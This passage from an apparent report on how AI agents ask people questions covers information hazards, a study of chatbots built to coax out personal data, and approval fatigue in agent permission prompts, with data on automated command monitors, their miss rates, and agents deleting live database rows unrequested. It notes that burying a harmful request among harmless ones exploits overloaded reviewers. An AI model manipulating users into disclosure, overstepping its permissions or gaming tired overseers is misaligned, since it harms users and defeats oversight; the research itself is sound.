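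Even very short answers can be hazardous, because twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one item from a million. If the teacher also explains why something is dangerous, the explanation goes into a dataset that other people may read and other models may be trained on. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that 16.9% of the outputs from several older language models contained memorised personal information.

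A query can also reveal the user's secrets to a third party. If an employee's agent asks the personnel department how much notice people must give before resigning, the question contains no private facts, but the department can guess why the agent is asking. Bostrom calls this a signalling hazard, because communicating reveals something about the sender. He also describes recognition hazards, where everyone knows something but can politely ignore it until somebody mentions it. An agent that asks in a family's shared chat whether to renew a couple's joint gym membership could bring up a separation that nobody has acknowledged.

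Details that are harmless separately can identify someone when combined. Suppose an agent asks an online forum for advice and mentions that its user lives in a town of 10,000 people. Adding the user's exact age might reduce the candidates to about 125, and adding their sex might reduce them to about 60. If the agent also mentions an occupation shared by one person in 100, only about one candidate might remain. A check for names or account numbers would not flag the message.

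Bostrom catalogues these hazards but does not try to estimate how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of sharing information. His typology can help a designer notice that a question carries a risk, but not decide whether to ask it.

### Datasets about dangerous knowledge

A good set of questions for testing whether an AI system knows how to make weapons could itself be useful to an attacker. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem in *The WMDP Benchmark* by using substitute questions. The benchmark, whose name stands for "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy", had 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Researchers could use it to measure a model's hazardous knowledge and to test unlearning, which is training that removes knowledge from a model.

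The experts who wrote the questions avoided the most dangerous knowledge and asked about things close to it. Some questions covered earlier research that a dangerous project would build on. Others covered less hazardous neighbouring topics, or single components that would do little harm without the rest.

The experts then flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team removed it immediately. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more specialists checked every question in those fields. Finally, the team assessed the whole set against US export controls, with help from outside lawyers.

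The filtering removed 122 sensitive biology questions, which the team kept private and used to check whether the public questions could stand in for them. Two language models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. On the public biology questions, unlearning reduced one model's score from 65.5% to 29.3% and the other's from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. So a researcher could use the public questions to estimate a model's knowledge of the sensitive material without publishing that material.

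This is good evidence for substitutes, at least in biology. But the substitutes were better at measuring hazardous knowledge than at showing where it ends. Unlearning also removed much of the models' knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which Li and colleagues had wanted to keep. They partly attribute this to the general text they used to preserve the models' other knowledge.

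The filtering also relied on each expert's own view of what was risky, and every additional checker was another person who read the sensitive questions. The team considered some of the remaining material safe to include because it was already public. Bostrom argues that being public does not always make information safe. A list of topics that experts have chosen for their relevance to weapons can draw attention to those topics even if every fact on it is publicly available.

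A newer dataset raises concerns about ownership and privacy rather than weapons. *YIELD* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) collects 2,281 interviews, court hearings and oral histories to train agents that draw information out of people on behalf of an institution. The transcripts were all in the public domain or had open licences, so others may copy them, but a person who gave an oral history may not have expected to help train a machine to question people. The published version also keeps the speakers' identities.

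### Chatbots that ask for personal details

Zhan's team wanted to know how much personal information a chatbot could obtain if someone designed it to ask. They randomly assigned 502 people to 12 chatbots, which combined three language models with four sets of hidden instructions:

- The ordinary chatbot had standard instructions to chat with the user.
- The direct chatbot openly asked for personal information in every reply.
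- The "user-benefit" chatbot first helped with whatever the user wanted, then asked for personal information.
- The "reciprocal" chatbot did the same, but also sympathised, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

The participants thought the study was about what it was like to talk to the chatbot. The researchers explained the study's real purpose afterwards and let people withdraw their data. A program then counted the pieces of personal information in each conversation, using a list of 103 categories.

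The direct and user-benefit chatbots obtained the most information, with no significant difference between them. The reciprocal chatbot obtained less, but still significantly more than the ordinary one. People felt that the direct and user-benefit chatbots were riskier and asked for too much. They rated the reciprocal chatbot less risky than those two and trusted it about as much as the ordinary one. Users expressed discomfort in about a third of the conversations with the direct chatbot, and one said they felt interrogated. Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot.

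Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal style the clear winner, although it did not collect the most personal information, because it seemed less risky to people than the other two malicious styles but still obtained significantly more than the ordinary chatbot. People also seemed to lie to it less often. The researchers checked some of people's answers against the recruitment company's records and confirmed that 40 people had lied. Of these, 33 had talked to the direct or user-benefit chatbots, four to the reciprocal one and three to the ordinary one. The three malicious styles asked for personal information at similar rates, so the difference seems to come from how they asked.

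The result also matters for agents that, unlike these chatbots, ask in good faith. A blunt question lets people notice what they are revealing and refuse or lie, which protects them but gives the learner worse data. A warm manner gets more honest answers partly because people stop being careful. An assistant trained to be friendly could therefore collect far more information than its task requires without anybody objecting, so people's sense of risk is a poor safeguard.

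People mostly disclosed fairly mild details, such as their age, hobbies or country, and gave sensitive ones less often. But some of the information was about other people. One participant shared the names, addresses and occupations of their siblings, who had no say in this and would probably never find out.

### Distress among the people who answer

A teacher who labels violent or abusive material has to look at it. Research on survey participants gives indirect evidence of how upsetting this can be for labellers. *Impact of asking sensitive questions about violence to children and adolescents* (2009) describes a national survey that asked 1,588 young people aged 10 to 15 about violence they had suffered, committed or seen. At the end, 23% said that the questions about violence had upset them. Some were distressed to learn from the questions that people their age did such things.

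The survey had no comparison group, and each person answered it only once. A labeller might see hundreds of disturbing items in a day, and a single survey can't show whether their distress would build up or they would get used to the material.

Protecting labellers also conflicts with getting reliable labels, because a common way to guard against wrong answers is to show the same item to several people. If one viewing has a 23% chance of upsetting someone, showing the item to five people will upset at least one of them about 73% of the time. Plain descriptions may reduce the distress, since Bostrom notes that a vivid account can set off reactions that a plain one does not, which he calls an evocation hazard.

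### Does asking about an act make it more likely?

Asking people about a behaviour can change whether they do it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. Parents sometimes worry, for example, that asking children about drugs will encourage them to try some. In the first demonstration of the effect, from 1980, researchers asked some people to predict whether they would do something socially desirable or undesirable. Asking seemed to improve behaviour in both cases. Of those who made a prediction, 31% later reported doing the desirable thing, compared with 4% of those who made no prediction. For the undesirable thing, the figures were 40% and 68%.

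A later experiment suggested the opposite. According to Marginal Revolution's *It can't hurt to ask?* (2006), Patti Williams and colleagues asked some of 167 undergraduates whether they intended to take illegal drugs and the others whether they intended to exercise. Two months later, the first group reported taking drugs an average of 2.8 times, and the second 1.1 times. *Should we ask our Children about Sex, Drugs and Rock & Roll?* (Fitzsimons and Moore, 2008) reviews this and similar work and concludes that questions can change risky behaviour as well as ordinary behaviour.

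The drug result is disputed. Three other researchers reanalysed the data and criticised the statistics and the conclusions. Fitzsimons, Block and Williams (2007) replied that they had repeated the experiment several times and that their warning still stood. The students also supplied the counts themselves, so the question may have affected what they remembered or admitted as well as what they did. A later study found no evidence that asking pre-teens about alcohol, tobacco or drugs led them to use any (University of Washington, *Asking kids about drugs doesn't prompt drug use, study finds*, 2017).

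*The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016) combined 94 tests with a total of 116,087 participants. It measured the effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between the average results of people who answered questions and people who did not, divided by the standard deviation (how much individuals vary). The last column below makes these figures easier to picture, using a standard conversion and assuming that 10% of people would have done the behaviour without answering questions.

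| Tests included | Number of tests | *g* | Share who do it after a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94 | 0.14 | 12.5% |
| Low risk of bias | 27 | 0.07 | 11.2% |
| Healthy behaviour | 34 | 0.17 | 13.1% |
| Unhealthy behaviour | 15 | −0.07 | 8.9% |
| Alcohol | 12 | −0.05 | 9.2% |
| Drug use | 2 | 0.28 | 15.6% |

The overall effect is small, and half as large in the most careful studies. Journals also seem to have published positive results more readily than negative ones, and correcting for this reduces the overall figure to 0.08. *The question-behavior effect*, a 2015 review, warns that the published estimates may be too high.

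For unhealthy behaviour, questions seem to have had either no effect or a slightly protective one. The figure for drug use is much higher, but it comes from only two tests, one of which seems to be the disputed student experiment. Wilding and colleagues also report a figure of 0.37 for risky driving, from two tests. This figure is hard to interpret because questions about dangerous driving could also make drivers more careful.

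Questions about small temptations still give some reason for concern. In *Questioning behavioural intentions increases both healthy and unhealthy snacking in three studies*, which involved 302 people in a laboratory, asking people about their intentions led them to eat more of both healthy and unhealthy snacks.

Asking people to predict what they would do had a larger effect (0.25) than asking what they had already done (0.07). Researchers have several explanations. Imagining an act may make it feel easier or more likely. A question may remind people of an attitude they already have, which would encourage those who like the idea and discourage those who don't. Or it may remind them how they think they should behave, so they act that way to avoid feeling inconsistent.

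These theories have very different implications for harmful acts. If the first is right, asking people about a crime leads them to rehearse it, but if the third is right, asking reminds them not to commit it. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and Miles, 2016) found little support for any of the theories across 116 tests.

### Evidence from suicide screening

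The best evidence about questions on a very serious harm comes from schools and clinics that ask people whether they have thought about suicide. In *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs* (2005), Gould and colleagues studied 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. ("Iatrogenic" harm is harm caused by medical care.) They randomly assigned classes to take a survey with or without questions about suicide. All the students took a second survey two days later.

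In the second survey, 4.7% of the students who had answered the suicide questions reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 3.9% of the others. Chance could easily explain a difference that small (*P* = 0.49). Straight after the first survey, average distress on a standard mood scale was 5.5 for students who got the questions and 5.1 for those who did not, also not a significant difference. Among students who had attempted suicide before, those who got the questions seemed less suicidal afterwards than those who did not, and depressed students who got them seemed less distressed than those who did not.

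This is reassuring but doesn't prove that the questions had no effect. Judging from the *P*-value, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 1.5 percentage points in suicidal thoughts to a rise of about 3.

Later reviews make it less plausible that asking people about suicide substantially raises their risk. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) combined 13 articles and found no significant harm. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) combined 18 studies and found a small reduction in suicidal thoughts (*g* = −0.13) and lower odds of suicidal behaviour (odds ratio 0.714). If 20 people in 1,000 would otherwise have engaged in such behaviour, that ratio implies about 14 would. Part of this evidence compares the same people before and after they took part, so some of them may have improved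 for other reasons.

The finding extends beyond teenagers. *Impact of screening for risk of suicide*, a randomised trial with patients in London who had signs of depression, found that screening did not seem to make them feel that life was not worth living. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* reports similar results for children aged 8 to 12 who were screened repeatedly.

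Asking about suicide appears safe, while asking about snacks makes people eat them. One possible reason for the difference is that suicide screening mostly asks about thoughts and actions people have already had, and this type of question had the weaker effect in Wilding's analysis. A question about suicide can also show concern and lead to help, and few people find suicide appealing just because someone mentions it. No trial has directly compared these explanations.

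### What the human studies mean for questions from an AI

These studies count against the general belief that mentioning a harmful act encourages it. An AI that asks a teacher whether some act would be terrible probably doesn't make the teacher want to do it. If a designer is worried, the AI can ask the teacher to judge a described case, which seems safer than asking them to predict their own behaviour.

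But nearly everyone in the studies already knew that drugs, alcohol and suicide exist. The experiments tested whether a reminder makes a familiar act more tempting, not whether a question can give someone an idea or detail they lacked, so they are poor evidence about the most serious information hazards. For example, someone who learns of a working payroll login from a question could misuse it without any change in attitude.

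The studies also measured averages, which can hide rare disasters. If none of 1,172 people does something terrible after reading a question, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 400. At that rate, a system that asked a million people could prompt about 2,600 of them to do it. Such rare responses matter a great deal when one person could cause a catastrophe, though they matter little when the question is about snacks.

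It is unclear whether an AI's questions would affect people more or less than a researcher's. In Wilding's analysis, the effect was 0.10 for questions on a computer and 0.23 for questions in person, though this difference could be due to chance. A chatbot doesn't fit neatly into either group because it is on a screen but responds like a person. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004), in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize "Benign" Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, found that questions affect people because they don't look like persuasion. When people suspected persuasion, they corrected for it if they had mental capacity to spare. Someone who distrusts AI might therefore be harder to influence, while someone who is busy or regards the assistant as neutral might be easier.

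Finally, people in the studies answered questions about their own behaviour, whereas an AI usually asks questions about what it might do itself. The studies therefore don't show whether an AI becomes more likely to do something after asking about it.

### Safer ways to ask

One precaution is to make the question more abstract. The agent moving medical letters could ask about "a folder of personal documents" instead of "Oncology appointments". This hides the illness but gives the teacher less information. If a user has ten folders of personal documents and would be happy for the agent to move only nine of them, a general yes will be wrong about the tenth. The WMDP questions kept most of their value because the team could check them against the private set, but an agent with one question and one user cannot make that kind of check.

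The learner can also choose a better-qualified person to answer. An expert is less likely to learn something new and dangerous from a question about weapons, and more likely to recognise which part is sensitive. But experts are expensive and scarce, so the learner can ask fewer questions, and people with the same training may miss the same hazards. An expert also can't answer questions about what a particular user wants. Knowing the answer can also make a person a target, which Bostrom calls a knowing-too-much hazard.

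A smaller audience reduces the risk of a leak. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of passing on a secret, the chance of a leak is about 3% with three readers and 39% with 50. Zhan's team ran their chatbots and analysis on their own university's computers for a similar reason. But a smaller audience also means fewer people can spot mistakes. Li and colleagues built a public benchmark partly because secret tests had made it harder for other scientists to study the same risks.

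Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. If an agent asks a colleague about "a folder whose name I have hidden for privacy", the colleague learns that the folder contains something worth hiding.

Asking for consent first lets people decide what to reveal or look at, but it can greatly reduce how much information is collected. Zhan's team also tested an ordinary form that invited people to share personal details in return for a more personalised conversation. Only 24% of people disclosed anything on the form, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to the malicious chatbots. Some of that difference may come from the effort of filling in a form, but people would probably have kept much of the extra information to themselves if they had thought about it. Consent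 also has limits, because users cannot give it on behalf of their siblings, and a labeller can't fully agree to see something without knowing roughly what it is.

The last option is not to ask. The learner then has to guess or hold back, and the teacher misses any benefit of being asked. Blades and colleagues argue that ethics committees have been too quick to restrict research on suicide, and should weigh the small risks of asking against the benefits participants would lose. In the payroll login case, though, the agent loses almost nothing by not asking the fired employee, because their former manager can answer the same question.

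## How repeated questions tire the teacher

A question like "May I delete this temporary file?" becomes dangerous only when repeated, unlike the question about the payroll login, which could do harm the first time anyone read it. The cause is approval fatigue, in which people take less care as requests for approval accumulate.

As with the backup files, if an owner clicks yes to everything, an agent that would otherwise hold back does better not to ask. If the agent is unsure about 100 folders, three of which hold the only copies of something, and asks this owner about each one, the owner will lose all three.

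Many products nonetheless rely on people's approval. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems and found that 15 ask the user to approve individual operations. A single instruction to Claude Code to reorganise a program's login code, for example, can trigger dozens of approval requests.

### Time, interruption, fatigue and habituation

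The most obvious burden of a question is the time it takes to answer. If the owner spends eight seconds on each question, 100 questions take about 13 minutes.

An interruption adds to the work of answering a question, because the owner has to stop other work and then get back into it. LazyDAgger's measure of a supervisor's burden includes both the interruption and the answering. An agent can interrupt less often by saving its questions and asking them together, though the owner still has to answer them all.

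Fatigue makes the teacher's answers worse. After checking many commands in a row, a person checks the next one less well, even when trying hard. A break should help, but saving up questions for one long session could make the problem worse.

Habituation means that people stop noticing something that keeps turning out not to matter. An owner who has approved 500 harmless deletions expects the next one to be harmless too, and will still expect that after resting. This is understandable, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous and careful reading takes ten seconds, the owner has to read for nearly three hours to find it. The remedy is for the AI to stop asking about harmless actions, so that a request signals something unusual.

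The problem is much older than AI agents. Wang and colleagues compare approval requests to browser warnings about insecure connections, which people clicked through more than 90% of the time. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) cites research on alarm fatigue, in which people respond less to alarms the more of them they hear, and on automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes.

### One dangerous command per session

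Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

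The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which another AI model reviews the agent's commands, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 |
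| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the automated check allowed, or about 5%. Using them as a second check would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, but it would have meant interrupting each of them throughout the session.

The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat.

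Approval fatigue predicts this decline, but the decline accounts for little of the overall failure. If the testers had stayed as alert throughout as they were at the beginning, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and the other 874 would still have got through.

So most of the failure must have another cause. Professional testers may already have had a habit of clicking yes from years of using other software. A handful of harmless prompts may also be enough to create the habit, in which case it would already affect the "early" figure. Some testers may have read the command without understanding what it would do, and rest would not have helped them. Others may have understood it but not cared, because the files weren't theirs.

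### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans. It therefore had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. In late October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps, so it now matters a great deal whether this comparison is sound.

The artificial setting is a bigger concern. A developer who approves the wrong command at work may lose a week of their own code. The testers risked nothing, and they may have realized that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. People who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, but the lack of stakes probably matters more, so 13.6% may be too low for people protecting their own work.

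The experiment also can't separate fatigue from habituation. That would require comparison groups, such as one that took regular breaks and another that saw dangerous commands more often. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

The check's catch rate alone proves little, because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. But Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. The check also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The August experiment suggests that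 few people are that careful, at least when nothing of theirs is at stake.

Real use shows a similar pattern. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. These users had real work to lose, which answers the main objection to the experiment. But they chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

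In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and asks for independent confirmation of a separate claim in the same post, that auto mode stops attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

### Approval in everyday work

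Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic concedes that most of the commands are probably routine.

More tellingly, the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are clearly reading them. However, people can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, while a command gives them less to have an opinion about. Plans also come up less often and cover more work, so reading them is more worthwhile. Still, the comparison shows that people don't always approve requests automatically.

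Many users have stopped the questions altogether. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Only 5% allowed all shell commands, but another 43% allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a script can delete files as easily as a command can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

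These shortcuts grant standing permission, so fatigue on one afternoon can affect what an agent does for months. Wang and colleagues add that clicks on "always allow" keep widening an agent's permissions, and nothing in current products narrows them again.

People may click "always allow" just to make prompts go away. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they did this, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Sixteen people are too few for a reliable percentage, but their answers show that a designer can't assume the click is a considered decision.

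*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files. The user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Since the collection includes only cases that went wrong, it can't show how risky automatic approval is, but it does show that too many questions can lead users to stop an agent from asking at all.

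### Careful people who don't check actions

A survey of 203 developers suggests that approval fatigue affects more than just careless people. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked how often developers approved seven types of agent action without close review, ranging from reading secret files to accessing the internet. For at least one type, 64% said they did this often or very often.

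The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. A developer can therefore study every line of code an agent writes and still approve its commands without scrutiny. Those commands can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear about more problems and face more prompts. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical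 or operational harm also reported less careful approval than the rest for six of the seven types of action.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Cautious people may also be more likely to inspect diffs.

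All of this is self-reported, and the sample was not representative. People may not know how carefully they read, and few want to admit to approving commands blindly, so the true rates could be higher.

The survey also shows that developers still feel strain when they hand work to an agent. Most of them (83%) said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision tasks very or extremely demanding, and half reported both. Developers who type less but check more can have less attention to spare even though their workload is lighter.

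### What experience does to reviewers

A one-time survey can't show people becoming less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows the same reviewers over time as they assess pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Their approval rate for AI agents' changes rose by 14.5 percentage points from the first tenth of those reviews to the last tenth.

The study checks three of several possible innocent explanations for the rise in approval of agents' changes. Approval followed each reviewer's experience rather than the calendar, so improvement in the agents during the year doesn't explain it. Smaller changes don't explain it either, because their typical size stayed flat. Nor did reviewers become more lenient in general, since their approval of people's changes fell over the same period.

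This is the best evidence that repetition changes how people treat real requests from AI. But reviewers may approve more for good reasons, such as having learned which agents to trust or how to give them instructions that lead to better code. To tell habituation from well-earned trust, someone would have to count the bad changes that reviewers approved early and late, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. About a third of the reviewers in the analysis did not become more approving with experience.

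### Fewer requests, but not more care

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest independent comparison with Anthropic's experiment. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

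Thirty-four of the participants had to allow or deny each action. They blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary ones, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study. The session was short, and each request described the action in everyday language. Participants also had a reason to stay alert, because seven of the 18 requests should have been denied, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones.

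This fits the idea that people stop looking when nearly everything is harmless, but the two studies differ too much to prove it. The unnecessary actions were also much milder than a clearly dangerous command. For example, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had asked for but many people would welcome.

Yan's other two groups give little support for the idea that the problem is the number of requests and that fewer would produce more careful answers. In one group, a model let eight routine actions through and asked the participant about the other ten, including all seven unnecessary ones. These participants spent an average of about 12 seconds on each request instead of eight, but blocked only 53.9% of the unnecessary actions.

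In the other group, participants first wrote rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then saw about 11 requests each and approved 67% of the unnecessary actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18 requests.

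Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so the study doesn't refute approval fatigue. The comparison is also weakened because Yan did not randomly assign everyone in the rule-writing group. But the study suggests that cutting the number of requests is not enough to make people careful. People who have written their own rules, or who know that requests are filtered, may assume that any request that reaches them is acceptable.

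### A reviewer with a limited capacity

If attention runs out, an agent that asks about everything could be less safe than one that asks selectively. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a model. A guard program gives each of an agent's proposed actions a risk score. It lets low-scoring actions through and escalates the rest, meaning that it sends them to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability *r* is the probability of stopping a dangerous action that the guard has escalated:

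*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − *C*))

The load is the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far, and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no errors in the first 25 requests. At a load of 45, the reviewer is 20 requests over capacity, so *r* has fallen by 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, to 0.6. At a load of 65, the reviewer is 40 requests over capacity and *r* is 0.2, where it stays for higher loads.

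Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a programming agent might propose, from installing a package to disguised commands that delete everything. If the guard escalates too few, it lets dangerous actions through itself. If it escalates all 125, the reviewer handles roughly the last 60 with a reliability of only 0.2. The safest setting lies in between:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
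|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, asking about every action is less safe than asking about 64% of actions, because it lets through 57% of the dangerous actions rather than 42%.

This is a simulation with no human reviewers. As Turan says, the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and nobody has fitted the curve to real people. For an everyday agent, the best share of actions to escalate would presumably be much lower than 64%, because most commands in ordinary work are harmless, whereas Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or a block.

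Judging by Anthropic's figures, Turan's model seems to overestimate how well reviewers perform. The reviewer in the model starts out perfect and never falls below 20%, but the testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The model also leaves out habituation, because 25 harmless requests tire the reviewer exactly as much as 25 alarming ones. The reviewer also can't recover by taking a break.

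Still, the table suggests that designers may reduce danger more by increasing reviewer capacity than by only adjusting how often an agent asks. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, choosing the best share to escalate cuts the danger let through from 57% to 42%. Doubling the capacity to 50 then cuts it to 22%. Splitting the work between two reviewers might have a similar effect, as might giving one reviewer breaks, if breaks restore attention.

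Overload can also be deliberate, since someone who wants a harmful request approved can bury it among many harmless ones.

### Agents waiting for people

Too many questions burden the person who answers them, and they also slow the agents, which have to wait for the answers. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's workforce in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* and concluded that human attention now limits what the company's agents can produce. By August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour that employees worked.

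Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. At that rate, an agent in a ten-hour session would work for two hours and wait for eight. Halving the wait would save four hours, while doubling the agent's speed would save only one. This puts the person under pressure to answer quickly, and saying yes is the easiest way to do that.

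Many employees can't read everything their agents produce. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) points to the study's estimates that reading a week's output from their own agents would take marketing staff 12 hours and engineers and researchers 424 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through less than a tenth of it.

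Employees have responded by spending more time managing agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of their interactive sessions devoted to this work rose from 10% to 22%. Few workplaces use agents this heavily, so these figures are a poor guide to the average office today, but they may show where other offices are heading.

If the agent on the laptop sits idle overnight because its owner is asleep, the owner usually loses very little. Hochstein notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Waiting becomes dangerous if it leads people to hurry their approvals or switch the questions off.

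Agents also make the queue harder to deal with by presenting every request as equally important. One engineer in the study compared them to children who sound just as upset about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. Working out which request matters takes attention before the person has answered any of them. Some employees have set up an agent to sort the other agents' requests. This could save a lot of attention, but if the sorting agent mistakes an urgent request for a minor one, the person may get to it too late.

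## What makes a question easy to answer correctly

Even an agent that rarely interrupts its teacher has to word its questions so that the teacher can answer them correctly, because rest does not help a person understand an unclear question.

### Five tests

A question is well formed if the teacher understands it, knows the answer or can find it out, can tell the options apart, can see what each answer will lead to, and can say "neither" or "I don't know". The agent on the laptop could fail any of these tests when it asks about the backup files:

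| Test | Wording that fails | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| The owner understands it | "Purge stale snapshot sets?" | "Delete the folder of old backups?" |
| The owner knows the answer | "Do these checksums match the ones on your external drive?" | "Do you have these photographs on another drive?" |
| The owner can tell the options apart | "Delete files older than 35 months, or older than 36?" | "Delete the whole folder, or keep the photographs?" |
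| The owner sees the consequences | "Free up 40 GB?" | "Free up 40 GB by permanently deleting this folder, including 212 photographs?" |
| The owner can decline to choose | "Delete the photographs now or tonight?" | "Delete the photographs now, tonight or never? If you don't know, I'll keep them." |

Each better wording fixes one fault and may leave others. "Delete the folder of old backups?" is clear, for example, but doesn't mention the photographs. A question that passes all five tests might include a few of the pictures and read, "These 212 photographs have no other copy on this laptop. Do you have them somewhere else?" The owner could then choose "Yes, permanently delete the whole folder", "No, keep the photographs and delete the rest" or "I don't know, keep everything for now".

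The agent has the most trouble checking whether the teacher knows the answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) points out that a vague question like "Can you provide more details?" is easy to answer but gives the agent little information, while few users could describe the internal state of a program's cache. People can also be sure of something false. An owner who wrongly remembers copying everything to a drive will click yes without hesitating. The agent can guard against this by asking the owner to plug in the drive and then looking for the photographs itself.

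### Efficient questions that nobody can answer

A learner that tries to narrow down the possibilities as fast as it can may offer options that people cannot tell apart. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) imagine a household robot that has to learn how fast to move when it picks up plates. Any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be right. To rule out half of the range with one question, the robot asks whether its user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but nobody can see the difference. Baum and Lang's participants had the same trouble with blurs halfway between a 5 and a 7.

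The robot in this example uses a popular method called volume removal, which gives a weight to each hypothesis about what the person wants and picks the question whose answer should remove the most weight. Bıyık and colleagues prove that no question scores higher by this measure than one with identical options. If the person picks between identical options at random, either answer has a probability of one half under every hypothesis, so every hypothesis loses half its weight. The total weight also halves, which counts as progress under this method, but the hypotheses are exactly as likely relative to each other as before. The method had worked in practice because its search usually stopped at some other question before reaching this useless one.

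### Taking the person's uncertainty into account

Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the highest information gain:

*I* = *H*(*q*) − E<sub>ω</sub>[*H*(*q* | ω)]

*q* is the person's answer, ω is their preferences, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a question with two options, entropy is 1 bit if both answers are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is how uncertain the person would be when choosing, averaged over all the preferences they might have. The best question is therefore one that the person can answer confidently but whose answer the robot cannot predict.

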